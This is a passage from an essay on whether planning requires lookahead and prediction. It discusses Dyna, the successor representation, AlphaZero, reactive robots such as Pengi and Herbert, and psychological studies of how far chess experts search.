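Suppose an agent always walks through three rooms in a row and finds a reward of 10 in the third. With a *discount* of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The agent's model predicts that room 3 follows room 2, so being in room 2 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. In a separate imagined step, the model predicts that room 2 follows room 1, so room 1 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each imagined step looks only one move ahead, but a search two moves deep would also have given 8.1. Sutton describes this as a series of shallow searches that together produce the same result as an arbitrarily deep one.

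Dyna is based on *dynamic programming*, a method for calculating the best behaviour from a complete model. Sutton notes that dynamic programming "never considers actual action sequences explicitly", only single actions. It compares these by their predicted results. Dyna therefore fails the lookahead requirement, under which planning must simulate sequences of actions, both because its lookahead happens before the moment of choice and because it never puts a whole sequence together.

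Sutton tested a Dyna agent in a maze on a six-by-nine grid. When the agent learned only from real steps, its routes to the goal got shorter slowly. When it also took 100 imagined steps in a model of the maze for each real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. In the middle of the second trip, the agent without a model had learned only the last move before the goal, because only that move had brought a reward. The agent with a model had already worked out good moves for much of the maze while it was still wandering near the start.

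An agent that relies on stored results can also be slow to notice changes. After 1,000 steps in another maze, Sutton blocked the short path and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the new path after about 800 more steps, and a third remained stuck. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path in place, only one version found it, the one that gave extra value to actions it hadn't tried for a long time. More imagined steps wouldn't have helped the others, because their models didn't include the shortcut.

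When a Dyna agent acts, it only applies its policy. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its execution as "fully reactive", since no planning comes between perception and action. According to *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, the policy and the estimates eventually become optimal, however much search the problem would otherwise need. But if a task is too large for a table of situations and actions, the agent needs a learning method that generalises from examples, and it is subject to that method's limits.

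The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Sutton co-wrote, defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. This includes the background planning that Bush and colleagues left out of their definition, as well as *decision-time planning*, which a system does for the situation it is in. The definition keeps the prediction condition and drops the timing condition. Under it, a Dyna agent plans during its imagined steps but not while it is following its policy.

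### Storing where a route leads

An agent can also store predictions about future states and combine them with rewards later. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, records how often the agent can expect to visit each state from its current one, with later visits discounted. In the three rooms, the entry for room 1 is 1 for room 1 itself, 0.9 for room 2, which is one step away, and 0.81 for room 3, which is two steps away. To find the value of room 1, the agent multiplies each number by the reward in the corresponding room and adds the results. With a reward of 10 in room 3, the value is 8.1, as before.

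If someone moves the reward to room 2, the value of room 1 becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9 as soon as the agent knows about the move. A model-free agent that stored only the value 8.1 has to learn the change by walking the route. A simple version that updates each room's estimate from the next room's takes three walks, even if it replaces each old estimate completely. Its estimate for room 1 is 8.1 after the first walk, 17.1 after the second and 9 after the third. It overshoots because its estimate for room 2 briefly includes both the new reward and the old one in room 3.

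If a new door takes the agent directly from room 1 to room 3, however, the stored visits are wrong, and the correct entry becomes 1, 0 and 0.9. The agent no longer goes to room 2, but the reward there still counts for 9 in the old entry. An agent that stored which room leads to which, and searched when it had to choose, would only need to update where room 1 leads.

| What the agent stores | After it learns that the reward has moved | After it learns that the route has changed |
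|---|---|---|
| A value for each room | Wrong until it relearns | Wrong until it relearns |
| Expected visits to each room | Right at once | Wrong until it relearns |
| Which room leads to which, searched at the moment of choice | Right at once | Right at once |

People seem to fall between the last two rows. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, though they adjusted somewhat to both.

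Kuperwajs and colleagues put the successor representation at the opposite end of a continuum from step-by-step simulation, because it predicts all future visits to each state in a single step. In between, a system predicts the results of longer stretches of behaviour, as when someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the station and then taking the train, but not about each street.

This is a good way to compare how much work systems leave until the moment of choice, but a less convincing reason to call the successor representation simulation. An entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent will certainly reach a room in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of reaching it in one. The agent can use the number to choose well without recording which future it stands for. It has predictions, and can compare actions if it stores separate entries for each one, but it doesn't step through future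 states. The entries are also reliable only if the agent keeps behaving as it did when it learned them.

### Turning search into habit

Soar's chunking is one way to store the result of a search. Suppose Soar faces the three-block puzzle with rules that list the legal moves but don't favour any of them. At this impasse, it tries moves on an internal description of the blocks and finds that moving C to the table leads to the goal. Soar then traces which facts this conclusion depended on and builds a rule from them: if the goal is x on y on z, and z is on x, and y and z are clear, then move z to the table. Next time, the rule applies and there is no impasse.

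The rule works for any three blocks, including blocks Soar has never seen, because it leaves out facts that didn't matter, such as the blocks' names. In this respect, chunking resembles the programs that store the reasons for a plan along with it. But Newell, Milind Tambe and Paul Rosenbloom found that some rules took so long to match against the current situation that they slowed Soar down.

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind developed to play chess, shogi and Go, does something similar with a neural network, and does it over and over. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move, which is its policy, and an estimate of who will win. The program trains the network by playing against itself:

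1. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly, that have done well so far, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there. The search passes this value back up the tree to the moves that led there, a step called *value backup*.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
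4. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's preferences, and its estimates towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in later games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search runs 200 simulations on the first, 560 on the second and 40 on the third. Training then pushes the probabilities towards those proportions, which are 25%, 70% and 5%. In later games, the search starts from better guesses, so it can use its simulations to find further improvements.

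The network learns a lot from this. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues reported results for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in much the same way. With search, it had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its preferred move without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, only slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Search still added more than 2,000 points, so the network hadn't learned to do everything that search could do.

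### Whether such a policy plans

A traveller who works out a route on Sunday and follows it on Tuesday has planned the trip, even if they think about something else the whole way. A defender of the timing condition can fairly reply that the traveller chose the route on Sunday and looked ahead then. But the same reply applies to the robot that searched overnight, because it settled on a move for each arrangement while it was searching. If a system chooses when it settles on an action, the timing condition doesn't exclude the robot. If it chooses when it acts, the condition excludes the traveller. Either way, the condition is a bad test of whether a system has planned.

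It is a better test of whether a system is planning now. The traveller on Tuesday and the robot in the morning are carrying out plans they made earlier. So is Soar when it applies a rule to the same blocks it learned the rule from.

When AlphaZero's network plays without search, it mostly faces positions that no search ever examined, so it usually has no earlier plan to carry out. It may do some lookahead internally when choosing a move, which researchers can find out only by examining trained networks. If it doesn't, it is using a skill it acquired through planning, rather than planning or carrying out a plan, like a chess player who sees the right move in a new endgame after analysing hundreds of others.

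A policy's history also affects whether it counts as the result of the system's own planning. If an engineer uses a model of a house to choose a thermostat's settings, that calculation is planning under the textbook's definition, but the engineer did it, and the thermostat only applies the result. The robot whose rules somebody typed in is in the same position, while the overnight robot did its own search. Two robots could therefore contain identical instructions, with only one carrying out its own earlier plan. This is acceptable as long as "carrying out a plan" describes where behaviour came from and isn't used to predict what either robot will do next.

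How a system responds to a change depends on whether it can look ahead again. If someone asks for C on B on A in the morning, the overnight robot's stored moves are useless, but it can search again if it still has its model. AlphaZero's network can't do this when it plays without search. If a new rule made stalemate a win for the player who forces it, a search using that rule would immediately start finding forced stalemates within its reach. The network alone would keep treating them as draws until someone retrained it.

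Many systems do some of their lookahead before the moment of choice and the rest during it. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of human choice called *plan-until-habit*, in which a person searches forward a few steps and then uses stored values for whatever lies beyond. The model reproduces the finding that people search less deeply under time pressure. Similarly, when AlphaZero plays with search, it examines some continuations and relies on its network's trained estimates for the rest. If planning required all lookahead to happen at the moment of choice, it would exclude both, although they are two of the clearest examples of planning in psychology and AI.

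## Agents that act well by reacting

AlphaZero's network and the robot that searched overnight can respond immediately because they searched earlier. In the 1980s, several researchers built agents that also responded immediately but had done little or no searching themselves. These agents test the prediction condition well because some of them seem to have no model from which anyone could work out the results of their actions.

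People often call such agents *reactive*, but the word has two meanings. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, calls a system reactive if it responds to changes around it, so a robot following a plan is reactive only if it keeps checking whether the plan is working and revising it. Other researchers use the word for systems that do little or no lookahead, and this section does too.

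### Kicking ice at bees

Pengi is a program that plays the video game Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees try to sting it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The bees can kick cubes too, and they change direction at random every few seconds. Agre and Chapman (1987) say in *Pengi* that the program engages in "apparently planful activity" without needing explicit models of the world.

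Pengi makes decisions with a fixed circuit of logic gates that has no memory. A separate visual system keeps markers on a few things that matter at the moment and reports on them to the circuit. The circuit responds to objects by their role, such as "the bee I am attacking", and has no names for individual bees, so the same wiring works for every bee.

In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) describes what he calls Pengi's best trick. No cube is in line with the bee, so no single kick can hit it. If the penguin kicks one of the cubes to the right, that cube will hit a second one and stop directly above the bee.

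| What Pengi sees | What Pengi does |
|---|---|
| No cube is in line with the bee, but a kick to the right would bring one into line | Sends the penguin to the left side of that cube |
| The penguin is next to the cube, and the second cube is still in place | Kicks the cube, which stops above the bee |
| A cube is above the bee, with nothing in between | Sends the penguin to the top of the cube |
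| The penguin is above the cube, and the bee is still below it | Kicks the cube down at the bee |

Agre and Chapman (1988) point out in *What are plans for?* that a conventional planner might take the same four actions, but for different reasons. The planner would make the last kick because that is step four of its plan, whereas Pengi makes it because it detects a cube in line with a bee, and would do the same if the cube had been there from the start. If the bee flies away after the first kick, Pengi responds to the new situation.

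To work out where a cube will stop, the visual system starts at the cube, moves along the direction of the kick until it meets something, and puts a marker there. Agre and Chapman call this visualisation and say that Pengi does no simulation, though Agre admits that the distinction is less clear than it appears. Working out where a cube will stop before kicking it is a prediction, so Pengi meets the prediction condition for sliding cubes, but for little else. When it makes the first kick, it doesn't represent the second one. Its designers knew that the first kick would set up the second, and they built this into the circuit.

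Agre reports that Pengi wins from time to time and plays slightly better than he does, but worse than Chapman, an expert. It does silly things in situations its designers hadn't wired it for. *Penguins Can Make Cake* claims that no planner could survive in Pengo, but doesn't test one. Pengi is good evidence that a program can carry out a purposeful series of actions without a plan, but weak evidence that it does so better than a planner would.

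### Layers of behaviour

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that predict even less. In a 1985 report, he divided a robot's control system into layers, each connecting sensors to movement. The lowest layer steers the robot away from anything close. The second occasionally picks a random direction. The third looks for a distant place that seems reachable and heads there. All three run at once, and a higher layer can override a lower one. When the robot crosses a room, it swerves around a chair because the lowest layer steers it away while the third keeps steering it towards the far side. No layer needs to identify the chair as a chair or work out a route around it.

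Brooks later described Herbert, a robot that collected drinks cans from offices at MIT. One part of Herbert finds a can, drives up to it and stops, but doesn't signal to the arm that a can is there. The arm starts reaching when the wheels stop turning, and the hand closes when something comes between its fingers. Each action creates the conditions that trigger the next one. If a person puts a can in Herbert's hand, the hand closes and the arm pulls back, just as if Herbert had found the can. Nothing in this chain contains information about what reaching or grasping will achieve, so Herbert fails the prediction condition much more clearly than Pengi does.

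### Reactions prepared in advance

Pengi's designers wired its responses by hand. In Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), a planning program produces the responses instead. It starts from descriptions of the available actions and builds a single universal plan that covers every ordinary plan for the goal. What happens in the world then determines which part the robot carries out.

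Suppose a robot working on the three-block puzzle has moved C to the table, and a child puts C back on A. A robot following an ordinary plan now puts B on C, which is a legal move, and then can't go on because A is at the bottom of the tower. A robot with a universal plan checks the arrangement again, finds C on A, and moves C back to the table. If the child instead puts B on C, the robot goes straight to the last move. *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989) describes such plans as prescribing reactions to various situations rather than committing to one future course of events.

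The planner has a model of what each action does, but the robot doesn't need one to use the finished reactions. The robot is much like the one that searched overnight, except that a separate program did the planning. Ginsberg questioned whether the reactions stay small enough to store.

The Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, relies on a library of stored procedures. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, used it to control Flakey, a robot at SRI, in the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. PRS keeps a list of its current goals and of its beliefs about the world. Each procedure has a condition that specifies when it is useful and a body made up mostly of smaller goals. PRS does the following repeatedly:

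1. It finds the procedures whose conditions fit its current goals and beliefs.
2. It chooses one of them, sometimes using other procedures that are about how to choose.
3. It starts on the first of the smaller goals, which may call for another procedure, and leaves the later ones open.
4. If it gets an important new belief or goal, it reconsiders what to work on.

Flakey found its way between rooms along corridors and around obstacles. When a person at a keyboard simulated a fault in one of the station's jets, Flakey stopped what it was doing and diagnosed the fault using real space shuttle procedures.

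PRS uses some lookahead, although it doesn't simulate a procedure before choosing it. One of its procedures for getting to a room begins by working out a route from information about which rooms are on which corridors. Each of the others also contains a rough prediction that certain steps will achieve a certain result in certain circumstances. PRS therefore meets the prediction condition.

| System | Who or what looks ahead | What the system does when it acts |
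|---|---|---|
| Brooks's robots | The designer | Each layer responds to sensors |
| Universal plans | A planning program, in advance | Checks the situation and takes the matching action |
| PRS | The people who wrote the procedures, and the robot when it plans a route | Matches procedures to goals and beliefs |
| Pengi | The designers, and the program when it works out where a cube will stop | Responds to what the visual system reports |

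### What plans are for

Agre and Chapman were mainly arguing against a view of how plans are used. AI researchers had usually treated a plan as a program, run by a simple device called an *executive* that knows nothing about the task. It can check whether the next step is possible, but not whether it still makes sense. Suppose someone is going to the kitchen for a pen. If the kitchen door is closed, a check before the next step will detect the problem. If there is a pen on a desk outside the kitchen, every step of the plan is still possible, but there is no longer any point in going.

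They suggest that using a plan is more like following directions. They gave three people who didn't know the area one sentence of directions for the three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions didn't mention a fence, a parking lot, or the missing street sign at one of the crossings. All three managed without difficulty, because they could see the streets and knew how to walk through a city.

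The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar view after studying people trying to use a photocopier at Xerox, whose help system treated their actions as steps in carrying out a plan. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards his objective and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can point to the objective at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning comes before it. She compares a plan to a map, which is useful because the traveller can also see the terrain. About twenty years later, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she maintained that the argument held equally well.

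These arguments are convincing about how people use plans, but they don't show that making a plan without lookahead is possible. Even if a plan never settles every movement, the planner may still have to work out where its actions lead. The Trukese navigator also seems to meet the prediction condition, since correcting for a current requires some idea of where the boat would otherwise go. Agre and Chapman themselves say that improvisation involves ideas about what might happen, and complain that another researcher misread them as denying this.

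In contrast, *Planning Agents* says that the essence of a rational agent is the ability to make and carry out plans. Georgeff and Lansky think that stimulus and response may be enough for lower forms of life, but that higher ones have to anticipate events. They accept that it often helps to delay decisions until more information is available. But an agent has to coordinate some activities in advance, and it has limited time for decisions once it is acting. The objection to relying on reaction is strongest when an early action rules out a later one.

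### Painting into a corner

Agre describes an agent that could make an omelette by repeatedly looking for something that needs doing and doing it. It wouldn't need to store the order of the steps, because most steps are impossible until the ones before them are done, as an egg can't be beaten until it is cracked. But he also points out that an agent can't take back a real action, whereas a search program can abandon one branch and try another.

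Omelette-making works this way because doing the steps in the wrong order is usually impossible, but a floor can easily be painted in the wrong order. Suppose a robot stands in a doorway that opens onto a dead-end corridor of three squares, numbered from the door. The robot can step onto a neighbouring square or paint one, but it can't walk on wet paint. It has to paint all three squares and finish in the doorway. If its rule is to paint any unpainted square within reach, it immediately paints square 1. The move is legal and leaves one fewer square to paint, but the robot can now never reach squares 2 and 3.

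A robot with a model could find the problem by simulating that first action, because the resulting state has no legal moves. Further search would find a seven-action plan: step to square 1, step to square 2, paint square 3, step back to square 1, paint square 2, step back to the doorway, and paint square 1.

A reactive robot can avoid the trap with a better rule, such as painting a square only when everything beyond it is painted, and otherwise walking on. If it can see the whole corridor, this rule lets it paint a corridor of any length without simulating anything. But the designer had to notice the trap to write the rule. If someone opens a door at the far end and asks the robot to finish there instead, the rule leaves it at the wrong door. A robot that searches can make a new plan from just the new goal and the changed map.

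Both sides accept that such tasks exist. Chapman calls reactive systems "inherently myopic" in *Penguins Can Make Cake* and says that many tasks require people to make and use plans. The two sides disagree largely about how common these tasks are. Agre thinks that everyday life is almost entirely routine and that the world is fundamentally benign. His evidence is careful observation of ordinary activities, such as his own walk to the subway. Such observations can show that routine matters, but not how often people have to look ahead to avoid a trap.

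### Whether excluding these agents is a mistake

Agre and Chapman say that Pengi makes no plans, and they consider "reactive planning" a contradiction in terms because planning should at least involve a plan. Brooks's 1985 report included planning among possible higher layers, not among the three described above. So neither system is a counterexample to the claim that planning requires lookahead, but both are evidence that organised, purposeful behaviour doesn't always come from planning.

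The fact that requiring prediction for planning excludes Brooks's robots counts in favour of the requirement. Herbert, one of those robots, and a thermostat both respond to sensors in ways that usually produce a result someone wanted. Herbert's behaviour is far more complex, but if planning doesn't require prediction, it is hard to explain why a longer chain of such responses would count as planning.

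The simulation condition is less plausible for PRS, whose designers did describe it as planning. When Flakey chooses a stored procedure for a faulty jet, it doesn't simulate anything, so it doesn't meet the condition. But it chooses the procedure for what it should achieve in the current situation, and can drop it if the situation changes. This is close to what made CHEF's use of old recipes more than recall. The prediction condition counts PRS as planning but not Herbert, which seems right, whereas the simulation condition excludes both.

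Pengi is harder to classify. It predicts where a cube will stop and uses the prediction to decide whether to kick it. If that were enough for planning, Pengi would be planning, contrary to what its designers say. Unlike a planner, though, it never works out a later action before it takes the first one. Planning may therefore require a system to organise several of its own actions in advance as well as predict their results, even if it never steps through the states in between.

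## How much chess experts look ahead

Chess masters can work out the result of any legal move, so they clearly meet the prediction condition. Psychologists disagree about how much masters do this before choosing a move, and the debate is confusing because people often merge three claims: that experts search little, that they search no more than weaker players, and that they don't search at all. A master who examines 50 positions is still searching, though far less than a chess program, and may or may not be searching more than an amateur.

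### Grandmasters thinking aloud

Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychology student Adriaan de Groot showed chess players, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, unfamiliar positions from real games. He asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if in a tournament. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the English version of his 1946 dissertation, reports that he expected masters to choose better moves and calculate further ahead than weaker players. The masters chose better moves but did not calculate further ahead.

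De Groot mainly compared five grandmasters with five experts, a chess rank just below master. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reports that he found the grandmasters chose better moves, decided sooner and familiarized themselves with the position faster. They considered about as many positions as the experts and searched to about the same depth. Even the grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations, a figure Newell and Simon also gave.

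This is good evidence that grandmasters search little, but weaker evidence that they search no more than other people, because the experts were also strong players and ten people are too few to reveal a modest difference. Players thinking aloud may also leave out some of their search, such as a familiar line they run through in a second.

### Patterns that suggest moves

De Groot found a much larger difference when he tested what players could take in at a glance. He showed four players 14 positions, mostly for two to five seconds each, and asked them to say where the pieces were. The grandmaster and the master each earned 93% of the possible points, the expert 68%, and a weaker club player 51%.

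The stronger players seemed to remember how the pieces worked together more than where each one stood. In one position, de Groot had put a black pawn where a black bishop should have been. The master assumed that Black couldn't be a whole piece behind and tried to work out where the missing bishop was. He ruled out one square because Black could castle, and another because the black queen could move there. He was more certain that these moves were possible than that the bishop existed.

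In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon asked players to rebuild both real and scrambled positions from memory. Stronger players were better at rebuilding the real positions, but not the scrambled ones. In later experiments, experts had a very small advantage on scrambled boards too, probably because these contain a few familiar arrangements by chance. The masters' advantage therefore comes mostly from knowing chess, not from a better general memory.

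Chase and Simon explained this with *chunks*, groups of pieces that often occur together and that a player stores in long-term memory as units. Someone who knows enough chunks, perhaps the 50,000 that Newell and Simon estimated, can remember a whole position as a handful of them. A chunk can also bring to mind the moves that usually work when it appears, and a judgement of who is doing better. On this account, a player chooses a move roughly as follows:

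1. The player looks at the board and recognises several chunks.
2. The chunks suggest one or two moves.
3. The player imagines the position after one of these moves and recognises chunks there too.
4. Those chunks either suggest a reply, so the player continues, or supply a judgement of the position, so the player can stop.

For example, suppose Black has castled, White's bishop is aimed at the pawn on h7, next to the black king, and White's knight and queen can quickly join an attack. An experienced player will immediately think of giving up the bishop for the pawn. Whether the sacrifice works depends on details, such as whether Black has a knight that can get back to defend h7, so the player usually looks a few moves ahead before playing it.

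Gobet and Simon later proposed that masters also store *templates*, larger patterns with slots for the details that vary. A template can be linked to plans and other templates, so a player who recognises a position from a particular opening may think directly of an endgame that often results from it, without going through the moves in between. This resembles the macro-operators that let STRIPS treat several actions as one.

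Chunking explains how players find moves without considering every legal one, but it includes lookahead, because steps 3 and 4 above are a search. A player can also skip those steps and play the first move that comes to mind. Memory experiments can't show how often players do this, because rebuilding a position is a different task from choosing a move. A more recent study of university students who were new to chess, reported by the science news site PsyPost, has the same limitation. The students' ability to rebuild real positions accounted for 35% of the differences in their ratings, while planning time didn't predict their ratings. But players may remember positions well because they have played a lot, which could also improve their search.

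### Playing with little time

If chess skill came mainly from search, strong players should lose much of their advantage when they have little time. In 1996, Gobet and Simon examined Garry Kasparov's results when he, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once. He had much less time for each move than they did, but he played only slightly below his usual level. In 2004, Bruce Burns compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game. The players who did well were largely the ones with high ratings in slow games.

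These results show that much of a strong player's skill works fast, but not that it works without search. Kasparov still had some time for each move. A player who searches quickly would also do well at blitz, so blitz results can't distinguish fast recognition from fast search. They also compare players only with one another, so everyone could play much worse at blitz without changing who beats whom.

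Other researchers found that search matters to experts too. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that chess research had exaggerated recognition and neglected search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which players chose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, which should interfere with search but not with recognition. Experts' play suffered more than novices'. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find mistakes in grandmasters' games, and found more when the players had less time.

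Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes to think about a position and compared their first idea with their final choice. Stronger players had better first ideas, but in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on their first idea. The players spent some time getting to know the position before they proposed a move, so even the first idea may have involved some search.

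The kind of position also matters. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) asked players for a quick choice, then for other candidate moves, and finally for the best move. Weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions, which depend on the next few moves, than in strategic ones, especially when they had little time. This makes sense if general knowledge can usually guide a long-term plan, while tactics often depend on the exact moves that follow.

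### Whether stronger players look further ahead

Holding thought de Groot's sample might have been too small to detect a difference in search depth. Neil Charness had reported one in 1981, among players ranging from weak amateurs to experts. Average search depth rose by about half a *ply* (a move by one player) for every 200 points of *Elo rating*, a measure of playing strength based on results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

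Gobet tested this with de Groot's method and one of his positions. He asked 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels, to think aloud for up to 30 minutes and then choose a move.

| Level | Elo rating | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 2200–2450 | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Expert | 2000–2200 | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 |
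| Class B | 1600–1800 | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 |

Average depth increased by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, close to Charness's figure. The number of positions examined did not differ reliably between skill levels, partly because individuals varied so much. One master examined 177 positions, and one class A player examined four. Another class A player followed the longest line, 23 plies, and Gobet suspects this player couldn't tell when to stop. Masters looked at fewer first moves and followed them further.

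Masters also chose better moves, and search explained only part of this. Ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and for 18% after Gobet removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions. He attributes some of the remainder to recognition, although he didn't measure recognition directly. The position was fairly easy, since someone with enough knowledge could judge it correctly by looking no more than nine plies ahead.

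Search may decrease again among the strongest players. In a 1990 study, Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes for each of several tactical positions. On average, masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions to a depth of 5.1 moves, while international masters and grandmasters examined 23 to a depth of 3.6. Gobet suggests that improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, making search easier, and later learn to judge positions at a glance, making much of the search unnecessary. The masters Gobet studied had probably not reached that later stage, since they were weaker than Saariluoma's best players. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from few players.

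### Estimating depth from people's moves

All these studies of depth rely on what players say. Another approach is to write a program that plays like a particular person and measure how far ahead the program looks. Researchers have found this difficult in chess because players might notice a huge number of features. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, four-in-a-row, a variant of tic-tac-toe in which a player wins by getting four pieces in a line on a four-by-nine board.

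Their program scores a board by counting certain patterns of pieces and multiplying each count by a weight. It then improves these rough scores with a best-first search. Suppose it is choosing for Black, who has two promising moves, which it scores at 2.3 and 1.8:

1. The program looks at the move that scored 2.3 and considers three replies by White. It scores the resulting boards at 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2.
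2. High scores are good for Black, so White would choose the reply that leads to 0.3. The program gives Black's move this value instead of 2.3.
3. The move that scored 1.8 now looks better, so the program examines White's replies to that.

The program continues like this for a while, dropping low-scoring moves. It adds random noise to its scores, and on each turn it overlooks some of the patterns on the board, as a person would when their attention lapsed.

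For each person, the researchers looked for the settings that made the program most likely to choose the moves the person had played. These settings included the weights, the amount of noise, the rate of overlooked patterns and the size of the search tree. They then ran the program with those settings and measured the length of the line of play it considered best for both sides. They call this length the person's *planning depth*, but it describes the program that best imitates the person, and nobody can check it directly against what the person was thinking.

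In games between 40 people, the program correctly predicted 41% of moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, far more than chance. It predicted worse without the tree search. It also partly predicted how long people took over their moves and which squares they looked at, although the researchers had fitted it only to their choices. This makes it more likely that people were doing something like the program's search.

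In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. By the last session, their estimated planning depth was about one step greater than in the first, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained about 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The same two changes appeared in 1,000 users of a mobile app, each of whom had played at least 100 games.

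To check their measure, the researchers also gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as it should if it reflects how much people think, but playing strength did not improve. According to the model, people with 20 seconds overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of the extra search.

The estimates of four to six steps are less reliable than the trend. They are higher than people's own reports and than some earlier results, partly because the program often keeps searching after it has found the move it will choose. A version that stops when more search is unlikely to change its choice gives lower estimates, and people's moves can't show exactly when they stop searching. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that depth rose with expertise whichever reasonable stopping point they chose.

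A more serious worry is that people may recognise patterns that the program doesn't include. A player who has learned a pattern that wins in three moves can find the win without searching, but the program has to search further to find it. Players' growing knowledge would therefore look like deeper search. The main result held in other versions of the model, but the researchers accept that they can't completely rule out this explanation.

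Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested memory and found that better players were better at rebuilding the patterns the program uses. They suggest that these players process each position faster and so can examine more of them. If so, recognition improves search. This may not fully apply to chess masters, who have practiced for years, because the players in the study had only a few sessions. The researchers also expect knowledge of subtle features to matter more in chess and Go than in the game they studied.

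### Playing a game for the first time

Some beginners may hardly look ahead at all. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested over 1,000 people on 121 games, almost all new to them. Most were like tic-tac-toe but had a different board size, number of pieces a player could place, or rule for winning. In some, completing a line meant losing. Some people judged how fair or fun a game would be before playing it, others played it for the first time, and others watched a game and predicted the moves.

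Collins and colleagues describe a model called the Intuitive Gamer. It scores each legal move by how much it extends the player's own line, how much it blocks the opponent's, and how close it is to the centre, without considering the opponent's reply. It then picks a move at random, favouring those with high scores. To judge whether a game is fair, it simulates a few complete games in which both sides choose moves this way, and checks who wins.

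The model matched people's decisions and judgements better than one that looked about five steps ahead and examined about 500 times as many boards. If it describes first-time players correctly, they imagine long sequences of moves only to find out what kind of game they are playing. They choose a move by comparing the immediate results of single moves. So they predict and compare, but they don't meet the lookahead requirement, because they never compare sequences of moves.

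The two studies together don't show that people start with a depth of one and reach about five with practice, because each depth depends on the model used to estimate it. The Intuitive Gamer scores each move by the progress it makes, while van Opheusden's program scores whole boards and uses search to correct its noisy scores. A better scoring rule can partly replace deeper search, so two models could imitate the same player at different depths. Only changes within one model, such as the increase over five sessions, are easy to interpret.

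### When players stop to think

Experts may also be better at knowing when to search. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the moves it would choose after searching one ply and 15 plies ahead. They defined the benefit of thinking as the difference in the player's chance of winning between the two moves.

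In one example, capturing a pawn with the queen looks best for Black after a search of one ply. But the capture leaves Black's king undefended, and White can sacrifice a rook to force checkmate. A deeper search shows that Black should offer to exchange queens instead, so thinking is very valuable in this position. In another position, the first move that looks good is also the best one, so thinking makes no difference.

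Players spent more time where thinking was more valuable. In ten-minute games, they thought for about 6.7 seconds longer when thinking would raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it wouldn't help. The link was stronger for better players. They also thought longer in positions where Stockfish's quick estimates were unreliable, even when its initial choice of move turned out to be correct.

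Thinking times aren't direct evidence that players were searching, because they don't show what a player was thinking about. But the players spent their time on much the same positions as someone who searched selectively would. To do this, a player has to sense that a position is dangerous before working out why, and could plausibly do so by recognising patterns. If so, a master's knowledge reduces how much they search in ordinary positions and prompts them to search in critical ones.

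### Which claims survive

Chess experts search little compared with chess programs or with the number of possible lines. A master in Gobet's study examined about 58 positions, and Saariluoma's strongest players examined fewer than half as many.

The claim that experts search no more than weaker players is true only for some measures and skill levels. Masters examined about as many positions as class A players but looked further ahead on average. Most players in these chess studies were experienced (class B players already know a lot of chess), so the studies provide little evidence about beginners. In four-in-a-row, where researchers could follow beginners as they improved, estimated search depth clearly increased.

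Chess experts do search. De Groot's grandmasters described lines of play in detail, and strong players choose better moves in complex positions when they have more time. Proponents of chunking didn't deny that experts search, since they treated recognition as a way of limiting it.

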